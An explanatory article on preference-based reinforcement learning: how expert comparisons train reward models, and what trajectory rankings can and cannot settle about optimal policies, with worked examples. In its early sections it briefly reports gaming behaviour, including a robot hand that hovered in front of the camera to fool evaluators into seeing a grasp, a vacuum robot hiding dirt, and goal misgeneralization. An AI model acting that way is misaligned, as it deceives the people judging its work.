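# How an expert's preferences over trajectories shape the strategy a reinforcement learning agent ends up with

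## From an expert's comparisons to a trained agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that follows each action, and a designer usually writes the rule that produces it. In preference-based reinforcement learning, an expert instead compares pairs of the agent's attempts and marks the better one in each pair, and the agent learns from these marks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to fit large language models to people's ratings, grew out of this idea. Researchers have become fairly good at making this kind of training work, but they have only patchy knowledge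 of how to predict what behaviour a particular set of preferences will produce.

### States, actions and returns

A small robot stands on a tiled floor, three tiles from its charger. Its *state* is the tile it stands on, and its *actions* are moves to neighbouring tiles. The direct route takes three moves and crosses a wet tile on the second. A detour around the water takes five. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one whole run, and a *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the robot uses to choose an action in each state.

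Suppose the designer sets a reward of −1 for every move, +10 for reaching the charger and a penalty *w* for stepping on the wet tile. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, which comes to 7 − *w* for the straight way and 5 for the detour. An agent that maximises return therefore walks through the water if *w* is 1.9 and around it if *w* is 2.1, while raising *w* from 3 to 30 makes no difference at all. Designers often shrink later rewards as well, using a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

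return = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The discount factor γ also affects which route the robot takes. With *w* at 3 and no discounting, the detour returns 5 and the straight route 4, so the robot takes the detour. With the same penalty and γ at 0.9, the straight route returns 2.69 and the detour 2.47, so the robot goes through the water.

### Why designers ask for comparisons

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives this sensitivity as a reason to avoid hand-written rewards and names four ways they can go wrong. The agent may collect the reward without doing the job, as when a vacuum robot hides dirt from its camera. The reward has to both define the goal and guide the agent toward it, and these purposes conflict. Some outcomes, such as a patient's death in a model of cancer treatment, ought to carry an infinite penalty, but the usual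 algorithms cannot process one, so the designer picks an arbitrary large number. Where several aims compete, the designer may not know how to weigh them against each other.

Tuning by hand is also slow. The reward in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, has eight weights. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), experienced practitioners were asked to set these weights, and the two groups in the study changed them 44 and 50 times on average.

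Comparing behaviors can be much easier than writing a reward function for them. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took an evaluator less than an hour to make. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips. It multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor built from height, joint movement and backward sliding, with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. This also produced a backflip, but they thought it was much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons.

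Wirth and colleagues distinguish an expert's preferences over actions ("from this tile, go up rather than right"), over states ("better to be on this tile than on that one") and over trajectories. Comparing actions is hard for the expert, who has to foresee what each move will lead to, but the algorithm then has little to do beyond picking the preferred action and generalising to states that nobody labelled. Comparing trajectories is easier for the expert, who only has to watch two runs and say which went better, but the algorithm must then work out which of the many states and actions deserve the credit. Trajectory preferences are the most common form, and also the most general, since a preference between two actions is a preference between two trajectories one step long.

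### The standard method

Muslimani and colleagues observe that most current methods still closely follow the one in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). In that method, an agent first acts more or less at random while software records what happens.

The software cuts pairs of segments, each one to two seconds long, from the recordings. A thousand segments make 499,500 possible pairs, so the software has to select among them. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and sent raters the pairs on which the models disagreed most, as a rough way to find the most informative ones. In some tasks this did worse than choosing at random. A human rater sees the two clips side by side and answers that one is better, that they tie, or that it is impossible to tell, in which case the pair is discarded. Raters took three to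 five seconds per answer on average.

The clips in a pair usually start from different situations. Wirth and colleagues wrote in the same year that they knew of no algorithm that could handle preferences between trajectories with different starting states. Christiano and colleagues told their raters to ignore how the agent had reached its starting situation and to judge only what happened in the clip.

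Next comes the *reward model*, a neural network that assigns a number to each step. Write S(A) for the sum of those numbers over clip A, and S(B) likewise for clip B. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two sums into the probability that the rater prefers A:

P(A ≻ B) = exp S(A) / [exp S(A) + exp S(B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(S(B) − S(A))]

Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, in that the difference between two players' points represents a chance of winning. The view that people judge a clip by its summed reward is an assumption, and *SP3O* (2026) notes that other researchers have challenged it.

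To fit the network, the software minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a single pair is

loss = −[μ(A) ln P(A ≻ B) + μ(B) ln P(B ≻ A)]

Here μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0 if the rater chose A, the reverse if the rater chose B, and both are ½ for a tie. Suppose clips A and B are each three steps long, and the tile robot goes around the water in A and through it in B. An early reward model gives the steps in A rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the steps in B rewards of 0.4, −0.3 and 0.4. The sums are 1.5 and 0.5, so the predicted chance that the rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If the rater chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, and the fitting step moves the sums slightly further apart. If the rater chooses B, the loss is about 1.31, and the step moves the sums closer together, with a gradient about 2.7 times as large.

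Raters sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random. When the two reward sums differ by 10, a wrong answer produces a loss of about 10 without this adjustment and about 3 with it.

The last step is ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent trains on the fitted reward as if it came from the environment. As its behaviour changes, it produces new clips, and the cycle starts again. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all their labels at the start, agents playing Pong, a table-tennis video game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, explain that the agent goes on exploring after the feedback stops, so the reward model has to extrapolate to situations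 it has no labels for, and its estimates can be much too high.

The method did well when new labels arrived throughout training. Christiano and colleagues tried it on eight simulated robot tasks, with 700 human comparisons for each, and on seven Atari games, with 5,500 each. They hid the *true reward*, the one built into the task, from the learner and used it to measure performance. They also tested a *scripted teacher*, a program that replaces the expert and always prefers the segment with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, and agents trained with 1,400 scripted labels did slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The Atari results were more mixed. Agents trained with scripted labels matched or nearly matched the usual results on Pong and BeamRider, but the agent that learned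 Q*bert from human labels never got past the first level. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small differences between people and the scripted teacher mean little.

The expert can also be an AI model. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, to label the behaviour of a simulated robot arm. Training still alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy.

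### Four links

The expert's judgements provide the labels used to train a reward model, the reward model provides the reward used to train a policy, and the policy determines how the agent behaves in new situations. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) groups the problems with this method by nearly the same stages, into those of the human feedback, the reward model and the policy.

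An expert's judgement can be wrong before any reward model is fitted to it. OpenAI reports that a robot hand meant to grasp objects instead learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The evaluators labelled in good faith what they could see. Adding thick white lines to the picture made depth easier to judge and solved that particular problem.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) points out that preferences depend on the reward only through differences between trajectories. In the worked pair above, adding 5 to the value of every step in both clips would leave the prediction at 0.73, so both reward models fit the labels equally well. Whether the agent would behave the same under both depends on the task. If runs can differ in length, the extra 5 per step gives the agent an incentive to prolong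 them.

The software fits the reward model to the expert's comparisons, but the agent then maximises it, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this mismatch may lead to suboptimal policies. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to a difference in timescale. The labels apply to whole segments, but the agent uses the reward one step at a time, and a model that predicts segment totals well can still be unreliable at individual steps. In work on language models, *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) says a related assumption is unproven, namely that a policy's score under the reward model will track its performance in later evaluations.

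Even with a faultless reward, a trained agent can end up pursuing the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that received a reward if and only if it picked up a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), it can occur when a proxy goal calls for similar behaviour to the intended goal in the training environments but different behaviour elsewhere.

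### Which strategy results?

It is an open question which *final strategy* results from a given *preference specification*, environment and learning algorithm, and how one could determine this systematically. A preference specification is whatever orders trajectories from better to worse, whether an expert's labels or a written rule. The learning algorithm includes its network, its budget of labels and its way of choosing clips. The final strategy is the characteristic behaviour of the policy once training has stopped improving it. Ju, Hei and colleagues (2024) encountered this question in *ELO-Rated Sequence Rewards* when they varied the preference rule in Pong, and left it to future research.

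An expert's preferences can change the strategy an agent learns. In the driving game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues trained one agent with raters who were told to reward overtaking, and it learned to overtake. They trained another with the same method on about 1,300 comparisons that favoured staying level with the other cars, and it drove alongside them for much of the game. Those two instructions are nearly opposite, and the effect of a small change in instructions is harder to predict. For the four-legged Ant robot, the raters' guide put standing upright first and used speed only to break ties. Nobody had predicted from the guide's wording that the agent trained on those labels would beat the ones trained by the scripted teacher, even when scored by the true reward. The emphasis on posture apparently helped it learn.

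A systematic study would hold the environment and the algorithm fixed and change one clause of the preferences at a time. It would train several agents on each version, because two runs can differ by chance. It would then use terms chosen in advance to describe how the agents behave, including in situations that training never covered.

Most experiments address an easier question, whether the agent scores well. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2022), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a benchmark in which a scripted teacher labels pairs by the true reward, with some deliberate errors, and experimenters compare algorithms by the true return their agents reach. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) still measures success on six simulated control tasks by the hidden environment reward. Return is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but it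 can't distinguish strategies that earn the same return. If the penalty for the wet tile is exactly 2 and there is no discounting, both routes to the charger return 5, though one robot arrives wet after three moves and the other dry after five.

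## Theory: what a ranking of trajectories settles about the best policy

Suppose an expert watches three trajectories of a self-driving car and ranks a safe drive above staying parked, and staying parked above a crash. A reward model that assigns them returns of 10, 0 and −50 reproduces this ranking, and so does one that assigns 10, 0 and −100.

Now suppose the car can choose between staying parked and a driving policy that ends safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. If a crash returns −50, driving returns 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4 on average, and the best policy is to drive. If a crash returns −100, driving returns 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1 on average, and the best policy is to stay parked. The best policy changes even though the expert's ranking is the same in both cases.

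When every action has a deterministic outcome, the ranking is enough to determine the best policy, because the agent only has to find the highest-ranked trajectory it can reach. When outcomes are random, a policy produces a mixture of trajectories, and its value depends on both their order and the size of the differences between their returns. For this car, the best policy changes when the return for a crash is −90.

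More comparisons of the same kind don't help. If the expert compares runs of the driving policy with a parked car, the expert prefers the drive in nine pairs out of ten, whether a crash returns −50 or −100.

An expert who sometimes picks the worse trajectory would reveal more about the returns than one who never does. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, a 2022 paper, distinguishes noiseless comparisons, which reveal only the order of the returns, from comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise, which also reveal their sizes through how often the expert picks the worse trajectory. But under the Bradley–Terry model, an expert would prefer a crash at −50 to a parked car only about twice in 10²² comparisons, and a crash at −100 far less often. No dataset would be large enough to distinguish these two rates. If all the returns were 50 times smaller, the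 rates would be 27% and 12%, which are easy to measure, but it's hard to imagine an expert who prefers a crash that often.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, raise the same objection for language models. People nearly always prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large. Preference datasets also usually contain only one comparison of each pair, which doesn't show how often people prefer one answer to the other. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only ordinal data (which of two answers is better) can always select the model that its developer would most prefer.

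Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for the better answer. Five labelers did this for over 25,000 pairs and reported that it took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the choices alone. This suggests that the amounts are more than noise, although a model trained on amounts has an advantage in predicting them.

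### Preferences over gambles

The car's expert could also settle the matter by saying whether it is better to stay parked or to drive with a 10% chance of crashing. The expert would then be comparing probability distributions over trajectories, which economists call *lotteries*. Every policy produces a lottery in a given environment, so an expert who can rank lotteries can rank policies.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that such a ranking amounts to maximising the average of some number exactly when the preferences satisfy four axioms. *Completeness* means that the expert can compare any two lotteries, though they may be indifferent between them. *Transitivity* means that an expert who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C.

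*Independence* concerns mixtures. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with two equally weighted coins. Both give chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other a banana. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer the coin that gives the apple, because the chocolate is the same either way and shouldn't affect the choice.

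*Continuity* means that if the expert ranks A above B and B above C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

If the expert's preferences satisfy all the axioms, each trajectory can be given a *utility* so that the expert always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. The utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. For the car, we can set parking at 0 and a safe drive at 10. The utility of a crash then depends on the expert's break-even risk, which is the chance of a crash that makes the expert indifferent between driving and parking. If that risk is 10%, a crash has a utility of −90, and if it is 1%, the utility is −990.

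### From whole runs to single steps

Standard algorithms normally assume a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the most recent step. A utility for whole trajectories does not have this form. Bowling and colleagues note that one can always turn a utility into rewards by setting the reward at each step to the resulting change in utility. But that reward may depend on the entire history, which the agent would have to remember.

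They add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, to obtain a Markov reward with discounting. Suppose the car waits for a minute before anything else happens, and that the discount factor γ for this step is 0.9. The axiom then amounts to saying that the expert's preference for driving over parking is 0.9 times as strong after the wait as it would be without it. Since experts report preferences and not strengths, the axiom expresses this through lotteries. For any two futures A and B, the expert must be indifferent between these two:

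- "wait, then A" with probability 1/(1 + γ), and B otherwise;
- "wait, then B" with probability 1/(1 + γ), and A otherwise.

If a safe drive is worth 10 and parking is worth 0, both lotteries are worth 4.74 plus the same small contribution from the wait. When γ is 1, the probabilities are one half, and under the axiom the expert doesn't mind which of two equally likely futures is delayed.

Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold if and only if there is a Markov reward r and a discount γ for which

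utility(step, then the rest) = r(step) + γ(step) × utility(the rest)

and the expert prefers whichever lottery has the higher average utility. The discount may differ from one step to another, and the familiar constant discount is the special case where it does not. They also give an efficient algorithm for constructing the reward from preferences that satisfy the axioms, and they have formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

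### Why a strict priority has no break-even point

People often state preferences as strict priorities, also called lexicographic orderings. Examples include the guide for the Ant robot's raters and the preference rules that Ju and colleagues tried in Pong. Such a rule need not cause trouble as a ranking of single trajectories, because a finite list of trajectories can always be given numbers in the right order. The difficulty comes when the expert applies the rule to lotteries.

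Suppose the expert puts safety first, so that any lottery with a lower chance of a crash is better, and uses the quality of the drive only to break ties. The expert ranks a safe drive above parking and parking above a crash. Continuity would then require some mixture of a safe drive and a crash to be exactly as good as parking. But parking is better than any mixture with a chance of a crash, and a mixture with no such chance is a safe drive, which is better than parking. No mixture is therefore exactly as good as parking, so the expert's preferences violate continuity.

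In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) use essentially this argument to show that no finite penalty can replace an infinitely bad outcome. If a crash returns −100, the car will drive whenever the risk is below about 9%, and if a crash returns −1,000,000, it will still drive when the risk is below about 1 in 100,000. In any one finite environment, a policy that is best under a large enough penalty is also best under the strict rule, because there are finitely many deterministic policies and so a smallest nonzero difference in risk between them. The same penalty may be too small in another environment, where an attractive shortcut carries a smaller risk.

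Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity, the expert's preferences still correspond to average utilities, but each utility is a list of numbers, and two lists are compared by the first number on which they differ. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to sequences of decisions. In their small illustration, an agent plans four steps ahead and tracks its probability of staying safe and its expected reward. From one state, it gives up a high reward on the right because the left is safer. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right for the reward.

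### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways a designer might specify a task: as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. The orderings may be partial, so the designer needn't rank every pair. For each kind of task, the paper gives examples that no Markov reward can express.

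Their main counterexample uses only two states and two actions. A robot moves back and forth between rooms A and B forever, and on each visit either lights the lamp there or leaves the room dark. The state is the room it is in. The designer accepts exactly two policies, "light A and leave B dark" and "leave A dark and light B". If both are optimal, then lighting A and leaving it dark must be equally good, and the same goes for B. But then lighting both rooms and lighting neither are also optimal, so no Markov reward can rank the two acceptable policies above the other two.

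The same thing happens with trajectories. Let the robot pass through A and then B just once, and let the expert prefer every run with exactly one lit room to every run with two or none. When A is lit, the expert wants B dark, so the reward must satisfy

r(A lit) + γ r(B dark) > r(A lit) + γ r(B lit)

which means that r(B dark) is greater than r(B lit). When A is dark, the expert wants B lit, which means that r(B lit) is greater than r(B dark). These can't both be true.

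Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to their fifth axiom. Under this axiom, putting the same step before two futures may weaken a preference between them but can't reverse it. Lighting room A violates the axiom because it reverses the preference about room B. One solution is for the agent's state to record whether A is lit. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, instead uses two rewards and sets a minimum total for each. For example, lighting a lamp could earn (1, −1) and leaving a room dark (0, 0), with a discount of 0.9 and minimum totals of 2 and −8. A robot that never lights a lamp fails because it totals 0 on the first reward, and one that always does fails because it totals −10 on the second. A robot that lights only one of the rooms meets both minimums, with about 5 on the first reward and −5 on the second.

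Abel and colleagues also identify a less interesting failure. If two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, no reward can make one better than the other from the start state. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences from the outset because the two policies lead to identical histories.

Inexpressible tasks also occur among randomly generated ones. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked 200 sets per setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward that made exactly those policies optimal. The proportion with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. It was higher when the acceptable policies only had to beat all the others and didn't have to be equally good.

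A designer can find out whether a particular task is expressible. Abel and colleagues give algorithms that either return a suitable reward or report that none exists, in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The version for trajectories is the simplest:

1. Treat the reward for each combination of state and action as an unknown.
2. Write the return of each trajectory as a weighted sum of these unknowns, where the weights come from the discount.
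3. For each preference, require the better trajectory's return to exceed the worse one's by at least a margin ε.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to make ε as large as possible.

If the largest possible ε is above zero, the solution is a reward that reproduces the ordering. For the two rooms, the largest possible ε is zero, so no such reward exists. The version for policies is similar, but it requires a model of how the environment responds to each action, because it uses how often each policy visits each state.

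A reward found in this way can still contain information that the expert never provided. If the car's returns have to lie between −1 and 1, maximizing the margin gives the safe drive a return of 1, parking 0 and the crash −1. Driving with a 10% risk of a crash is then worth 0.8, so the car drives rather than parks. The even spacing between the returns comes from the algorithm, which maximizes the margin.

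In one experiment, Abel and colleagues used their method to design a reward for a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent sometimes slips sideways. They accepted only two policies, both extremely cautious near the fire. An agent trained on the designed reward quickly learned one of them. An agent trained on the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, came close to the acceptable policies but on average didn't quite match them. Both rewards are meant to make the agent reach the goal and avoid the fire, but they favour slightly different strategies.

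Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them.

### Several aims and aversion to risk

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study whole classes of tasks. They say that a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies correctly, which is stricter than requiring it to make the right policy optimal. They first show that when an agent has several rewards, such as one for speed and one for safety, a single Markov reward can express the combined objective only if that objective is a weighted sum of the separate ones.

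This excludes many natural objectives, including strict priorities among rewards, maximising whichever total is lowest, and maximising one reward once another has reached a threshold, except in degenerate cases where only one of the rewards matters. For example, if a delivery robot serves two customers and tries to raise the smaller of their totals, its best next delivery depends on who has received less so far. But under a Markov reward, there is always an optimal policy that looks only at the current state.

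Bowling and colleagues show that constraints on averages also violate independence. Suppose an expert wants the fastest policy whose crash risk is at most 1%. The expert prefers a slow policy with a 1% risk to a fast one with a 2% risk. Mixing each policy half and half with one that never crashes lowers the risks to 0.5% and 1%. Both mixtures are acceptable, so the expert now prefers the one that contains the fast policy.

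Risk aversion is another common preference that a Markov reward can't generally express. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this by applying a function that flattens out, such as a logarithm, to the amount received. Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, a designer can't replace a reward with another whose returns are the logarithm of the original's, except in trivial cases.

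Their proof relies on a theorem that qualifies the car example. If two Markov rewards rank *all* infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then their returns differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant, so the ranking determines the best policy.

Long trajectories contain trade-offs. Suppose a run lasts a week, with no discounting, and each day is a safe drive worth 10, a day parked worth 0, or a crash, after which the car can drive again the next day. Six safe drives and one crash return 10 if a crash counts as −50, and −40 if it counts as −100. A week of parking returns 0. An expert who compares these two weeks therefore reveals which of the two crash values fits their preferences, without considering a lottery.

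However, Skalse and Abate point out that the theorem can fail if the ranking leaves out trajectories that could never happen in the environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where every run branches away from the others and then ends, a different reward can change the gaps between returns in any way that preserves their order. The original car example is a tree with three branches.

They also consider instructions about what an agent *could* do, such as "always be able to return to the start". For any particular environment, some ordinary reward expresses such an instruction, but the designer has to work out which states the agent can return from. No single reward expresses the instruction in every environment.

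### Best policies without a reward

A best policy may exist even if no reward expresses the expert's preferences. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) calls a policy optimal if, from every history that can occur, no other policy leads to a lottery that the expert prefers. The paper assumes finitely many observations and actions and a fixed number of steps. An optimal policy then exists whenever the expert's preferences over lotteries of attainable trajectories are complete, transitive and *consistent*.

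Consistency is a weaker form of independence. If B is at least as good as A, then mixing each of them with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, must leave B's mixture at least as good as A's. Mixing can turn a strict preference into a tie, but it can't reverse it. Continuity isn't necessary.

The proof works backwards from the end of a run. At the last decision, the agent picks the action that leads to the best lottery. At the decision before that, it picks the best action given what it will do later, and so on back to the start. Consistency ensures that an improvement on one branch never makes the whole lottery worse.

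Two of their examples have an optimal policy but no reward that expresses the preferences. One is the strict priority with a tie-breaker, which violates only continuity. The other is an expert for whom some event is an unacceptable risk. Among lotteries with no chance of the event, this expert prefers the higher average utility. The expert ranks every lottery with some chance of the event below all of those, and compares such lotteries only by the size of that chance. In the car example, the expert prefers a safe drive to parking, but given a 10% chance of a crash, no longer cares whether the other 90% is a safe drive or parking. These preferences violate independence, because a strict preference has become a tie, but they are still consistent.

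Completeness and transitivity alone do not guarantee a policy that is optimal at every point in a run. In Colaço Carr and colleagues' counterexample, an agent chooses twice between "hold" and "press", with a fair coin flip after each choice. The expert counts presses as good if the run is certain to begin with a hold followed by heads, and as bad otherwise. At the start, nothing can guarantee heads, so the best plan is to hold both times. But if the agent holds and the coin lands heads, that beginning is now certain, and the expert wants the agent to press. No policy is optimal both from the start and after heads. The expert's preferences violate consistency because mixing in a run that begins differently turns a press from good to bad.

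"Hold both times" is still the best plan as seen from the start, but the agent has no policy that the expert will keep endorsing as the run unfolds. A designer who judges policies only by their prospects at the start might not consider this a failure.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) looks for a different kind of solution when preferences don't come from a reward, the *von Neumann winner*. This is a policy, possibly randomised, whose trajectories the expert prefers at least half the time to those of any other policy. If parking and risky driving are the only options, this criterion always selects driving, because driving wins nine comparisons in ten however terrible the crash is. So even a complete record of the expert's choices between trajectories doesn't determine the best policy unless someone also chooses a criterion for "best".

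### Limited data, training and networks

The theorems describe what would be optimal given complete preferences. In practice, the expert labels a few hundred or a few thousand pairs, and the reward model has to estimate the rest. For preferences that do come from a reward, *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* finds that learning from comparisons need not be much harder than learning from the reward itself. The result assumes a minimum slope for the *link function*, which converts the difference between two trajectories' returns into the probability that the expert prefers one to the other. The logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model has a slope of 0.25 when the returns are equal and about 0.00005 when they differ by 10. Comparisons between very unequal trajectories therefore give almost no information about the size of the difference, even though that size matters for outcomes such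 as a crash.

The assumed link function may also be wrong. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) presents a method that doesn't require knowing it. The method uses preferences to estimate which of two policies has the higher value, but not by how much, and updates the policy toward the better one.

Training may also stop short of the optimal policy. Abel and colleagues explicitly leave out the effect of a reward on the learning process, while Skalse and Abate require a correct ranking of all policies because training in complex environments rarely finds the best one. In the two-room example, a designer could give the robot 1 point for lighting A and 1 point for leaving B dark. The best run lights only A and scores 2, and exactly one room is lit, as the expert wanted. If training falls short, the robot may light both rooms or neither and score 1, which the expert dislikes. Lighting only B would also satisfy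 the expert, but it scores 0.

Finally, the agent's network may be unable to distinguish situations that call for different actions. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that an agent with limited memory can be optimal only if, whenever it can't tell several histories apart, some action is best in all of them. Otherwise the agent has to trade off doing well in one history against doing well in another, and the sizes of the gains and losses matter again, even in a deterministic environment.

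Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, give an example with a language model that can't tell three queries apart and must use one strategy for all of them. With numbers chosen to fit their example, the utilities are:

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Strategy B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

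Strategy C is the best choice overall, but it does not rank first on any query. Earlier work showed that standard training from preferences behaves like a Borda count, a voting system in which a candidate gets a point for each rival ranked below it. Strategy A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so training selects A.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond this way of counting. For any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there are utilities for which even unlimited, error-free comparisons lead to a result far below the best one available. The ratio of the best result to the one obtained can grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies the model has. This is a worst case, and comparisons will work much better with the utilities in many tasks.

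## Preferences written as rules: Pong and task automata

The effect of a human expert's preferences on a strategy is hard to study because nobody knows exactly what those preferences are. A rule written in code avoids this problem, because the experimenter knows how it will label every pair of trajectories and can change one clause and train again. Ju and colleagues did this in Pong, and the results led them to ask how an expert's preferences relate to the final strategy.

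In Pong, the agent controls the right paddle and plays against the computer. A player scores a point when the opponent misses the ball, and the first to reach 21 wins. The score of a game is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21.

Ju and colleagues' method rewards the agent using Elo ratings of whole trajectories instead of the game's points. A scripted rule compares the trajectories, which can be up to 5,000 steps long, and software converts the results into a rating for each one. The agent then learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small.

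### From comparisons to ratings

An Elo update first predicts the result of a comparison from the two current ratings:

expected result for A = 1 / [1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / scale)]

It then corrects A's rating by some fraction of the surprise:

new rating of A = old rating of A + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 if A wins, ½ if they tie and 0 if A loses. B's rating falls by as much as A's rises. The scale in chess is 400, so a player who is 400 points ahead has an expected result of about 0.91. The constant K controls the size of each correction. Ju and colleagues set it to 0.04 times the scale, which would be 16 in chess units.

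Elo's expected result is the Bradley–Terry probability in different units. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) point out in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that each Elo update is a gradient descent step on the cross-entropy loss, the same loss the standard method uses to fit a reward model.

A rating covers a whole game, but PPO needs a reward for every step, so Ju and colleagues spread each rating update evenly over the trajectory. If a game of 1,000 steps gains 8 rating points, each step gains 0.008. They justify this by assuming that the errors in the ratings of individual steps are independent and follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped. Under that assumption, an even split is the most likely way for the errors to add up to the required total.

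The even split also avoids a problem with discounting. The discount factor in these experiments was 0.99, so a reward that arrives 1,000 steps later keeps only about 0.004% of its value. If the agent received the whole rating at the end of the game, the rating would have almost no effect on the opening moves. The drawback is that a good return and a pointless movement in the same game get equal credit, so the agent has to play many games to learn which moves are good.

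### A slow defeat or an even chance of winning

Suppose a rule ranks Pong games by score and, when two defeats have the same score, ranks the longer one higher. Consider three games:

- A is a 21–10 win.
- B is a 21–0 defeat that lasts 1,200 steps.
- C is a 21–0 defeat that lasts 1,000 steps.

The rule ranks A above B and B above C. All three games start with a rating of 1500, the scale is 400 and K is 16. The software makes each comparison once:

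| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1500 | 1500 | 1500 |
| After A beats B | 1508.0 | 1492.0 | 1500.0 |
| After B beats C | 1508.0 | 1500.2 | 1491.8 |
| After A beats C | 1515.6 | 1500.2 | 1484.2 |

The first comparison is between equals, so the expected result is 0.5 and A gains 16 × 0.5 = 8 points. In the second, B starts 8 points behind C and has an expected result of 0.488, so it gains slightly more than 8. In the third, A starts about 16 points ahead and gains only 7.6.

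The ratings are in the right order, but the gaps between them are strange. B is 16.0 points above C and A is 15.4 points above B, so lasting 200 extra steps in a hopeless defeat raises the rating slightly more than turning that defeat into a win. This happens because Elo uses only the winner of each comparison, regardless of whether it was ahead on score or only on the tie-break.

Suppose the agent can either play safe, which always leads to B, or play a risky style that leads to A half the time and C the other half. The risky style has an average rating of 1499.9 and B is rated 1500.2, so an agent that maximises its average rating would choose certain defeat over an even chance of winning.

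If the software compares A with B a second time, A wins again, and the ratings become 1523.3, 1492.5 and 1484.2. The ranking hasn't changed, but the risky style now averages 1503.7, so the agent should take the chance. If the software instead repeats the comparison between B and C, the ratings become 1515.6, 1507.8 and 1476.6, and the certain defeat is better by almost 12 points. The expert's preferences are identical in all of these cases, but the best policy depends on which pair the software happened to draw twice.

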